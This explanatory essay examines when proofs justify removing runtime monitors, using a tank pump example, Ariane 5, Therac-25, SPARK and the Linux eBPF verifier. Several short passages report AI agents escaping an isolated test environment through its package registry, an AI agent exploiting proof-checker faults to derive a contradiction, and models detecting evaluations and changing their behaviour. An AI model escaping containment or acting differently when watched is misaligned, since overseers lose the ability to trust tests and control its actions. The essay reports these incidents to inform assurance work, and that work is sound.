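# When proofs and pre-deployment evidence justify removing runtime monitors from AI systems

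## What a proof covers and what a runtime monitor adds

Engineers can gather evidence that software behaves correctly before anyone relies on it, through proof, analysis or testing. This evidence is *static assurance*. They can also attach a *runtime monitor*, which observes the system in use and raises an alarm, blocks an action or hands control to a backup. Most systems where failure has serious consequences have some of both. When the static assurance becomes very strong, with a proof or something close to one, someone may propose switching off the monitor, because it costs money every day and has perhaps never caught anything.

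Whether it is sensible to remove a runtime monitor depends on what the proof covers, which is usually less than the word "correct" suggests. For example, suppose a pump drains a tank. A sensor reports the water level as a percentage, and a function looks up the pump speed for that reading in a table with entries numbered 0 to 100. Engineers have proved the function correct for inputs from 0 to 100. But if the tank is full and the sensor's calibration has drifted slightly, the sensor can send 101, which the proof does not cover.

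### The proof as a conditional

A proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do. For the pump function it might be that the speed lies between 0 and 3,000 revolutions per minute. A proof also rests on *environment assumptions*, conditions on the hardware, inputs, users or surroundings that it takes for granted. The pump proof has one that matters, namely that the reading x is a whole number from 0 to 100. The theorem joins the two:

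if 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, then 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 3,000.

When the function receives 101, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover what happens. The function reads whatever number is in memory past the end of the table and passes it to the pump.

The team could have proved the theorem by running the function on all 101 inputs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that such a run is a proof rather than a test because it covers every case. Real programs have far too many states for that, so the usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Each of these facts concerns one state or one step, and together they cover runs of any length.

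Theorems about working software are also conditional. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves behaviour. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the proof applies only if the compiler succeeds and the source program runs without undefined behaviour, which means operations whose behaviour the C language does not define. Accessing an entry past the end of a table is one such operation, so if the pump's engineers had used CompCert, a reading of 101 would void both the guarantee about the function and the one about its translation.

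The line between what a proof covers and what it assumes is the *environment boundary*. In the pump it runs between the sensor and the function, and the team can move it. They could add a line of code that changes negative readings to 0 and readings above 100 to 100, then prove the enlarged function correct for every whole number, with no assumption about the range. But the new code is a *runtime check*, the smallest kind of runtime monitor. A runtime check is a test inside the program, such as whether a number fits its storage. Each assumption the team drops also makes the proof harder and narrows what they can prove, according to *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), in the newsletter Computer Things.

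### Four ways a proved system can still do harm

A proved system can still fail if an assumption is false, the specification omits something, a component the proof relies on is faulty, or the version in use differs from the one the engineers proved.

A well-known example of a false assumption predates program proofs. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The people at an emergency threat-assessment meeting did not believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof would probably not have exposed the problem, since the program and its specification would both have rested on the same model of the world, which omitted the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to say that such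 proofs show "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions, rather than "correctness".

Assumptions can also hold when a proof is written and fail later. Computer Things gives the example of an outside vendor changing the format of its responses. An accurate model matters even more when someone is trying to break its assumptions. In July 2026, AI agents left an isolated test environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software components. According to Kang and Kim, tests of the environment had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the deployed registry could also send requests to other servers. A proof that modelled the registry as the tests did would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

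An incomplete specification is harder to notice, because the system still matches its documents. The pump's specification does not require the pump to run faster when the tank is fuller, so a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, and the tank overflows. Smith describes a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer amends the specification to forbid 1, the program may then return −1 and −14. Something similar happened with *leftpad*, a routine that pads text to a given width. Volunteers proved versions of it correct, but Computer Things explains that the proofs were about the text's length in characters. Some writing systems combine several characters into one visible symbol, so padded text in those systems comes out the wrong width on the screen.

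The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If that is even roughly right, a better proof against the same specification would not prevent most of these accidents.

A proof holds for the running system only if certain unproved components, such as the hardware, runtime library and proof checker, work correctly. Together, these components are called the *trusted computing base*. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls the trusted computing base the main threat to the validity of a verification result, and adds that every proof about a real artefact has one.

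It has become less clear how much to worry about bugs in the proof checker. In October 2025 Computer Things described bugs in theorem provers as far rarer than all the other ways verified code goes wrong. AI systems have since begun to search for them. Kang and Kim report that two 2026 releases of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed four soundness faults, which let the checker accept something that is not a proof. An OpenAI model helped find one of them, and adversarial testing by AI found the other three. An OpenAI agent used one fault to derive a contradiction in two separate ways, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including any safety theorem. The faults did not make existing Lean proofs false, but they give a team that relies on such a proof a reason to run it through a second, independently written checker, one of the remedies Kang and Kim list.

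The last and most mundane way is to prove one version and ship another. An update to the pump might shorten the table to 51 entries to save memory, and the lookup for an ordinary reading of 80 would then go past the end of the table. The same problem can arise with unchanged source code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for C programs that relies on whichever version of the Clang compiler the user has installed. A different version or different settings could change what the program means, and the developers leave it to users to prevent that. The nuclear industry can be stricter. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the engineers compile with CompCert and avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof. Proof-checking software verifies CompCert's proof again each time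 someone builds the compiler from source.

AI products change quickly, and the deployed version can differ from the tested one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case, though it involved reviews and tests rather than a proof. The report covers three changes to the company's programming agent in spring 2026. One was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, and the agent lost track of why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and internal use. An unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. User complaints revealed the problem, and Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff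 will use the exact public build.

### How strong the evidence is

Few teams have a machine-checked proof, and the evidence they have instead varies in strength. Such a proof is the strongest form of static assurance because it covers every case within its assumptions and a program has verified each step. Static analysis comes next. A tool examines the code without running it and can rule out only the kinds of fault its makers built it to find, such as reading past the end of a table. Engineering arguments, in which people reason from physics, data sheets and design documents, are weaker. Their most organised form is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. The weakest form of evidence is evaluation on samples, in which the team runs the system on chosen inputs and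 counts the failures.

Samples rank so low because safety is a claim about all inputs. One bad input refutes it, and good inputs establish it only if every possible input has been checked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the same ordering in a scale of eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee at level 0, through ad hoc tests and automated attacks, to a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9 and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Even the guarantees at the top levels hold only relative to a model of the world.

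That qualification affects how a team should grade its own evidence. The machine-checked proof of the pump function assumes that readings stay between 0 and 100, and the team probably believes this because the sensor's data sheet gives that range. The evidence for the pump as installed is therefore only about as strong as the data sheet.

Most evidence about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, comes from samples. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, states that the predictions of today's complex models come with no safety guarantees. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers it impractical to formally verify language models before deployment, because their internal reasoning is opaque and developers keep updating them. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, sort safety methods by whether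 they cover tested inputs, an assumed distribution of inputs, or every possible action. None of the methods they place in the last group acts on the model itself.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in real use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Some models can also tell an evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records. Tests of such a model may therefore show little about how it behaves once deployed.

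### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can watch the property that the engineers proved, the assumptions behind the proof, or the consequences in the world, and each kind catches different problems. On the pump, the first would check that the speed lies between 0 and 3,000, the second would check that the reading lies between 0 and 100, and the third would be a float switch at the rim of the tank that cuts off the inflow when the water reaches it.

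| What goes wrong | Check on the speed | Check on the reading | Float switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption: the sensor sends 101 | Catches it only if the stray number is out of range | Catches it | Trips if the water reaches the rim |
| Incomplete specification: the speed stays at 0 | Misses it | Misses it | Trips |
| Faulty trusted computing base: a compiler error selects the wrong table entry | Misses it, since every entry is in range | Misses it | Trips if the pump runs too slowly |
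| Different version: the table has only 51 entries | Catches it only if the stray number is out of range | Misses it | Trips if the pump runs too slowly |

The proof can make the check on the speed redundant, because that check will never fire as long as readings stay in range and the underlying machinery works. The proof does not make the check on the reading redundant, because it only assumes that readings stay in range.

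Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck, in *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, turn this into a method. The team proves before deployment that an assumption α implies the desired property β, then monitors only α in use. This helps when α is easier to monitor than β. In their example, a protocol keeps program threads from using a shared resource at the same time, and they proved it safe for up to two competing threads. A monitor then only has to count the competing threads. If there is a third, the property may or may not still hold, and the system can issue a warning or switch on the more demanding detector that monitors β directly. Advocates of proof for AI systems also keep this kind of monitor. The self-driving car in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has monitors that test whether the assumptions of its world model still hold and take backup action if they do not, which is a form of runtime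 assurance.

The float switch is the only one of the three that catches the missing requirement, because it works without a theory of what went wrong. The sceptical officers of 1960 and the users who complained about Claude Code served the same purpose. The drawback of monitoring consequences is that they come late. A float switch still leaves time to act, but for a missile launch or a leaked password, such a monitor may only be able to record the damage.

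### What removal can mean, and why teams want it

"Removing the monitor" can mean several things. A team can delete the check on the reading, or keep it but apply it to a random sample, say one reading in a thousand. Sampling at that rate would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching a sensor stuck at 101 for 5,000 readings, but would almost always miss a single stray 101. The team can also let the check write to a log without blocking anything, which helps engineers repair the pump later but doesn't protect the tank in the meantime. Or it can never install the check, which attracts the least attention and leaves the team with no record of how often the assumption failed.

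Teams often have good reasons for removing a monitor, and they can weigh those reasons numerically against the faults it would still catch. The most obvious reason is the computation it uses. Hinrichs and colleagues cite a detector for race conditions, faults that depend on the order in which threads touch the same data, that could slow Java programs tenfold or more. Delay is a separate reason. Ferrando notes that a monitor in a car or a surgical robot has to reach its verdict within a strict time limit.

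Privacy is a reason not to use monitors that read users' conversations. When bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, the company's evaluations missed the problem. InfoQ (2025) traces the bugs to infrastructure, request routing and compilation, which sit beneath the model. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. Closer monitoring would presumably have shortened the search, but it would have meant reading the conversations of users who had not agreed to it.

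A monitor raises a *false alarm* when it intervenes although nothing is wrong. Monitors that check a proof's assumptions are prone to this. As Computer Things observes, engineers sometimes add an assumption only to make a proof easier, so the code may still work when the assumption is false. If the number after the end of the pump's table happened to be a sensible speed, a check that shut the pump down at 101 would cause the flood it was meant to prevent.

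Finally, a monitor is additional software that can itself be wrong. It can halt a healthy system, and it can block only what passes through it, so someone has to show that nothing can bypass it. Developers built the verifier that relies on Clang to gain assurance about monitors themselves, and that assurance has its own trusted computing base.

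## Ariane 5 and Therac-25: safeguards left out because of an analysis

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began. A number in its software had become too large for the space allotted to store it. The engineers had known that this could happen at that point in the program, but had concluded from an analysis that it would not. A decade earlier the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had given six people massive overdoses of radiation. Its maker had relied on software for much of the protection that hardware provided on an earlier model, and had left programming errors out of the safety analysis.

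Nobody had formally proved either program correct, so these accidents are not evidence that a proof would have failed. Both teams still left out a safeguard because they trusted their static assurance, which was an engineering argument for Ariane and a calculation of failure probabilities, backed by testing, for the Therac-25. Investigators later reconstructed much of their reasoning.

### Seven risky conversions

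Ariane 5 steered using two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement and sent the data to the main computer. One unit was active and the other was a running spare. According to the official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the units' software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The designers' target was for each unit's computer to use at most 80 per cent of its capacity. Every protective test uses some of that capacity, so they looked for tests they could leave out.

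The team analysed every operation that could raise an exception, which is a signal that an instruction cannot be carried out normally. They were particularly concerned about converting floating-point numbers, which can be very large, into 16-bit integers, which run only from −32,768 to 32,767. Operations on seven variables could overflow this way. The team protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, because they reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was horizontal bias, which indicates how precisely the unit has aligned itself and depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.

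On Ariane 4 the value stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. If the bias grows in proportion to that velocity, a value that used only 20 per cent of the range on Ariane 4 would use all of it at the same point in an Ariane 5 flight.

Sources disagree about how good the analysis was even for Ariane 4. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call it correct for the Ariane 4 trajectory and defend the missing protection on the principle that a team that has proved a condition impossible need not check for it. But the Lions board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood which values the bias might take after lift-off. The designers' conclusion was true of Ariane 4, but "proved" overstates how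 they reached it.

The omission was also hard to find later. The source code did not refer to any justification for it, and the volume of project documents made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to notice. The Ariane 5 partners also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial units, so the requirements lacked the figures that would have contradicted the assumption.

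### From an oversized number to two dead units

The board reconstructed the failure from telemetry, the code and the two units, which searchers recovered near the launch pad. Times here are measured from the command to start the main engine.

- **−3 seconds.** The units enter flight mode. Their alignment function, which works out their orientation while the rocket stands still, keeps running and is due to stop 50 seconds later.
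- **About 7 seconds.** The rocket lifts off, and the alignment function no longer computes anything meaningful.
- **36.7 seconds.** In the spare unit, the horizontal bias exceeds the 16-bit limit. The conversion raises an exception and the unit shuts down.
- **About 0.05 seconds later.** The active unit, which runs the same software, shuts down for the same reason. It sends the main computer a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data.
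- **Immediately afterwards.** The main computer treats the pattern as flight data and swings the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that has not occurred.
- **39 seconds.** The rocket is now flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. It starts to disintegrate, which triggers its self-destruct system.

*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (370 million dollars) and a year's delay.

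The alignment function ran in flight because, on earlier Arianes, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. They used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the function, but the project kept it so that the rocket would share software with its predecessor. The overflow happened about ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off.

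The computer did detect the overflow, so the usual account of a missing check is only half right. The team had left out the code to handle the bad value on the spot, so the general rule for exceptions applied. The specification required the unit to report the failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor. Lions identifies the shutdown as the decision that "finally proved fatal".

The rule made sense for random component failures, which were the kind its designers had in mind. When a component breaks at random, stopping the computer and switching to the spare is a good response because the spare is probably healthy. But a design error is present in both units, and similar inputs trigger it in both. On flight 501, the spare had already stopped when the main computer needed it. Le Lann concludes that engineers may rely on identical spares only if they have proved the design correct,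 and that otherwise the spares must differ from one another.

So a runtime monitor's response switched off two working computers over an error in a function that no longer served a purpose. The rocket might have survived with less monitoring. If the conversion had stored a wrong number without raising an error, the damage would probably have stayed inside the alignment function. Le Lann would presumably disagree, since his paper describes the horizontal bias as a value that goes to the main computer and affects the nozzles. But he worked from the report of the board, which had examined the code, and that report calls the horizontal bias an internal result of the alignment function.

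The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency accepted both recommendations and promised that the units would no longer shut down their processors on detecting a fault. However, a broken unit may then keep sending data that is plausible but wrong, so something downstream has to check it. Le Lann suggests that the main computer should have done this, which would not have affected the inertial units' 80 per cent target. On flight 501 the main computer could have rejected the diagnostic pattern, but because both units had stopped, it would have had no better data to steer by.

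### Whether a written assumption would have exposed the error

Suppose the engineers had replaced their informal reasoning with a real proof. The line of code is public, and appears in the lecture slides of Miné (2012), in *Introduction*. It divides the horizontal bias b by a constant s, which sets the scale, and converts the result to a 16-bit integer. Leaving rounding aside, the theorem would be:

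if −32,768 ≤ b/s ≤ 32,767 whenever the alignment function runs, the conversion never overflows.

As with the pump, the theorem is still true when its condition fails. On Ariane 5, the condition failed about 30 seconds into the flight. The proof could have helped only if it had led someone to check the condition against the Ariane 5 trajectory.

Jézéquel and Meyer think this would probably have happened. They advocate stating in each routine's code the conditions its inputs must meet. Reviewers would then have checked every use of the routine against those conditions and seen the mismatch. They also mention checking the conditions while the program runs, though they doubt that the workload target would have allowed this in flight. A runtime check would not have saved the rocket anyway, because in their approach a violated condition raises an exception, and any exception shut these units down.

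Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts the claim about reviewers. Someone would have had to write the condition down correctly and show it to people with both the expertise and the flight data to question it. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example gets the condition wrong. It applies to an integer, although the failure occurred during conversion to an integer, and it sets an upper limit but no lower one. Garlington adds that the scale matters, and the division by s in the actual code supports this. The partners had also deliberately left the trajectory out of the specification, so reviewers would not have found the flight data there. Jézéquel later replied that his and Meyer's paper had been much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

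Garlington has the stronger argument because the partners had already discussed the risk and dismissed it, and I think most readers of the board's report would agree.

*Static analysis by abstract interpretation* (Miné, 2013) notes that Polyspace, a static analysis tool, detected the Ariane 5 bug. A warning alone would have given the team little new information, because their own analysis had also listed the conversion that caused the bug as one that could overflow.

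Besides a written condition, Le Lann wants proofs about the whole launcher before anyone writes the software. His method would have required the customer to state the range of horizontal velocity for Ariane 5 specifically. That would very likely have exposed the error, because nobody can derive a false condition from correct trajectory data. The benefit comes from having to establish the assumption again for each new rocket. A proof of the software changes little if a project can simply accept the assumption, as the Ariane partners did.

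A realistic test would have exposed the failure without any proof. The project had planned to include the real inertial units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified. The board accepted the arguments for this decision as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on earlier qualification or on use in Ariane 4. When investigators later ran the units' software with the actual trajectory of flight 501, it failed as it had in flight.

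The Lions board recommended that every mission-critical device come with a "declaration of limitation" stating the operating restrictions that follow from how it was built. For the inertial unit, that would have included the largest horizontal bias it could handle. The board also wanted trajectory data in the specifications and test requirements, so that engineers could compare the limits with it. And it asked the project to search all flight software for implicit assumptions about the values of quantities, and to give the documents that justify design decisions as much attention as the code.

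### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because the equipment that produced and evened out the X-rays absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

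The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this. An interlock blocks an action, here switching on the beam, unless certain conditions hold. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The paper draws on lawsuits and regulators' files and has gaps, particularly about how AECL developed the software.

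AECL's March 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and assigns them probabilities. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. On that basis, it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either figure. These numbers may describe how often a correct program goes wrong on imperfect hardware, but the analysis did not cover whether the program was correct.

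Eleven machines went into use. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner give the following estimates for the six overdoses:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
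| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

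The Tyler accidents happened because an experienced operator typed fast. She entered X-ray mode by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the program did not detect edits. One part of the program positioned the turntable for the new mode while another kept the beam settings for the old one, and nothing checked that the two matched.

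The second Yakima accident had a different cause. Like Ariane's failure, it involved an overflow, but this one silently disabled a runtime check rather than setting off a drastic response. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. During set-up it added one to this variable on every pass, several hundred times. The variable occupied a single byte, which holds at most 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at such a moment.

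The remaining monitors misled the staff. The beam was too concentrated for the instruments that measured the dose, so they gave low readings. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", but it classed the stop as a minor pause, and the operator pressed a single key to continue. She was used to such pauses. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and people who see alarms that often learn to carry on.

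### What the Therac-20 had been hiding

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used its Therac-20 for teaching, and whenever a new class arrived, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble would then disappear for months. Borger found that the students were triggering the Tyler bug by editing the treatment data in unusual ways. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

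The Therac-20's lack of overdoses therefore reflected both its software and its interlocks. Anyone who took it as evidence about the software alone would have overestimated how safe the software was. The blown fuses provided the information needed to correct this, but nobody treated them as a sign of a software fault until Borger looked. A team that wants to remove a safeguard because nothing has ever gone wrong should first find out how often the safeguard has acted, and why.

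AECL's programmers had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25's electron mode, and the company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which people use the software, so software that was safe in one system may not be safe in another. The environment changed in both accidents. Ariane's inertial software moved to a rocket with a different trajectory, and the Therac routines moved to a machine without the circuits that had made their faults harmless. The Therac change was easier to overlook because the treatments stayed much the same.

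A proof would have helped more with the Therac-25 than with Ariane, because the Therac-25's known faults lay in the program. An engineer would have needed to prove that the one-byte variable is never zero during set-up, and the proof fails at 255, where adding one gives zero. The Tyler fault involved several tasks running at once, which is harder to reason about, but an attempt to prove that the turntable and the beam settings always agree would also have failed. No proof about the program would have revealed that the dose instruments gave false readings in a concentrated beam, unless someone had separately questioned the assumption that they were accurate.

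### How the interlocks came back

AECL was slow to accept that the machine needed independent protection. After the Hamilton accident, it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. It improved the switch arrangement and claimed that this made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. A consultant to the clinic and the Canadian radiation authority both asked for an independent device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. The only monitoring that still worked was people noticing injuries, and AECL's safety claim made people less likely to recognize an overdose. When the first Yakima patient developed a strange striped burn, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of this claim.

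Users kept pressing AECL, and a clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. In February 1987, after the sixth accident, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment. The approved repairs included a device that shows the turntable's position and a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Like the float switch on the pump, the circuit works without anyone knowing what went wrong. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

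In its last safety analysis, AECL tried to decide function by function where hardware interlocks were needed, based on an outside consultant's inspection of the code. For beam shut-off, symmetry control and dose calibration, the consultant found the code straightforward and saw no way for it to go wrong, so AECL added no further hardware interlocks. For scanning and energy selection, the consultant also found no faulty path, but the code was too complex and the time too short for much confidence, so AECL fitted interlocks that work without the computer. Leveson and Turner approve of the caution in the second decision but find the first hard to understand, because all these functions ran in a program whose tasks shared memory without proper synchronisation, so a fault in one task could upset another that looked correct on its own.

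## SPARK and Linux eBPF: proofs that replace runtime checks

The Ariane 5 and Therac-25 teams left out safeguards because of reasoning done by hand. In SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, and eBPF, a part of the Linux operating system, software does the reasoning, partly so that programs can run without runtime checks. Both guard against faults such as reading past the end of an array. SPARK's users are developers who want their own code to be correct, while eBPF may receive code from someone trying to take over the machine.

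### How SPARK makes a check redundant

When an ordinary Ada program uses an index outside an array, a runtime check raises an exception and interrupts the program. AdaCore's *Enhancing Verification with SPARK and Ada* points out that this blocks buffer overrun attacks. AdaCore develops the SPARK tools, including GNATprove, which tries to prove before the program runs that no such check can fail.

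For each operation that could overflow, leave its permitted range or run past the end of an array, GNATprove generates a *proof obligation*, a logical statement that the operation is safe. According to *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), automatic solvers such as CVC5 and Z3 settle most obligations, and the few that remain need a person to guide an interactive prover. A solver searches for a counterexample, a set of values that is consistent with everything known at that point in the program but makes the runtime check fail. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the check is redundant.

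IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) contain a small example, a procedure that writes a character into position Index of a text S. It has a precondition, which is a requirement on its callers, that Index lies within S. Suppose S has positions 1 to 5. The obligation for the write is then:

if 1 ≤ Index ≤ 5, then 1 ≤ Index ≤ 5.

This is trivially true, so the write needs no check. The real work is at the calls, because GNATprove generates an obligation for the precondition at each one. If a loop counts i from 1 to 5 and passes i + 1 by mistake, the obligation becomes:

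if 1 ≤ i ≤ 5, then 1 ≤ i + 1 ≤ 5.

The solver finds the counterexample i = 5, and the programmer corrects the loop. If the index comes from a keyboard, it could have any size, so the proof fails until the programmer adds a runtime check before the call. A SPARK program therefore still checks a value when it enters the program, but not every time the program uses it.

### Before the checks come off

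Once GNATprove has proved every obligation, the team can compile with -gnatp, which suppresses the runtime checks. AdaCore's *silver level*, a guide to this kind of proof, says the resulting code is comparable in efficiency to C or assembly, but gives no timings. The efficiency gain also depends on the compiler, which may omit suppressed checks but doesn't have to, according to GCC's *Run-Time Checks*. The same manual page warns that using the switch sacrifices safety if the program has bugs or receives invalid data.

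The guarantee requires GNATprove to prove every obligation, but developers can leave some unproved. They can mark parts of a program for GNATprove to skip, and the guarantee does not extend to those parts. They can also dismiss an obligation that the tool cannot prove, with a written justification. AdaCore gives the maximum time between resets as an example of a justification. Suppose a device counts milliseconds in a signed 32-bit integer, which overflows after about 25 days. An engineer might dismiss the warning because operators restart the device every week. If they stopped restarting it, the program would not detect the overflow with its checks off. The team would be relying on an assumption much like the one about Ariane's horizontal velocity.

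AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* says the proof is sound only after flow analysis, a separate pass that looks for problems such as variables the program reads before giving them a value. The proof also depends on the compiler, which stays in the trusted computing base because GNATprove reasons about source code.

Another gap is that GNATprove does not prove that callers written in another language, or in Ada outside the SPARK subset, meet the preconditions. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, part of the company's process for safety-critical car software, requires all language-defined checks to stay on in non-SPARK code. Developers may disable a particular check there, but at the two strictest safety levels they must then write a replacement by hand.

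*Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (2017), a report by SPARK users, explains that suppressing runtime checks is risky even when almost everything is proved, because a single unproved check can undermine proofs elsewhere in the program. Suppose line 1 computes a value and line 2 uses it. GNATprove may prove line 2 safe by assuming that line 1's check passed, since otherwise the program would have stopped there. If line 1's check is unproved and the team suppresses it, a bad value can reach line 2, even though the tool has marked that line as proved.

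The glider's developers also found that Ada's validity check on a floating-point number sometimes failed unexpectedly after the glider had sat level and still on the ground for a long time. An exception ends a SPARK program, so a team that keeps its checks has to plan for what happens when one fails. Clamping values to their limits, like the extra line of code for the pump, stops checks from failing, but the developers found that it usually hides bigger flaws.

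### How the eBPF verifier accepts a program

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and can access all of the machine's memory. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports a talk by eBPF's creator, Alexei Starovoitov, who explained that eBPF needs "practically no run-time checks" because the kernel verifies each program before running it. Avoiding these checks helps because code that handles every arriving packet has to be fast. Facebook once used an eBPF program against an attack that flooded it with 500 gigabits of traffic per second.

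The verifier, a static analysis tool inside the kernel, simulates a program along its possible paths and records what each value could be. The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, gives examples. A byte read from memory lies between 0 and 255, so after multiplication by 14 it is at most 3,570. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier uses a minimum of 9 on the path where the test succeeds and a maximum of 8 on the other. It also tracks whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown.

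The verifier uses this information to decide whether each memory access is safe. Suppose a program needs to read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet. Packets vary in length, so the program must first test whether this one has at least 14 bytes. On the path where the test passes, the verifier records that the first 14 bytes are safe to read, and the program can read any of them without another check. If the program omits the test, the verifier rejects it. As in SPARK, one check where data enters from the environment replaces many later checks.

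The eBPF verifier has to prove programs safe without human help and within a limit of a million instructions, so it takes shortcuts and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes u bytes, and the second starts at u and takes at most 800 − u, so the writes can never pass byte 800. But the verifier tracks the two sizes separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It adds the maxima to get 1,600 and rejects the program.

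### Faults in the verifier

If the verifier accepts an unsafe program, it can give an attacker control of the kernel, whereas rejecting a safe one is only a nuisance. *Code-Survey* (2024), which used a language model to analyse the code's history, lists 425 bugs in the verifier's main file, three times as many as in the next file, though most of these may not be security holes. In *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues examined the part of the verifier that tracks values across 16 kernel versions. They found 27 previously unknown bugs, which unrelated kernel changes later fixed.

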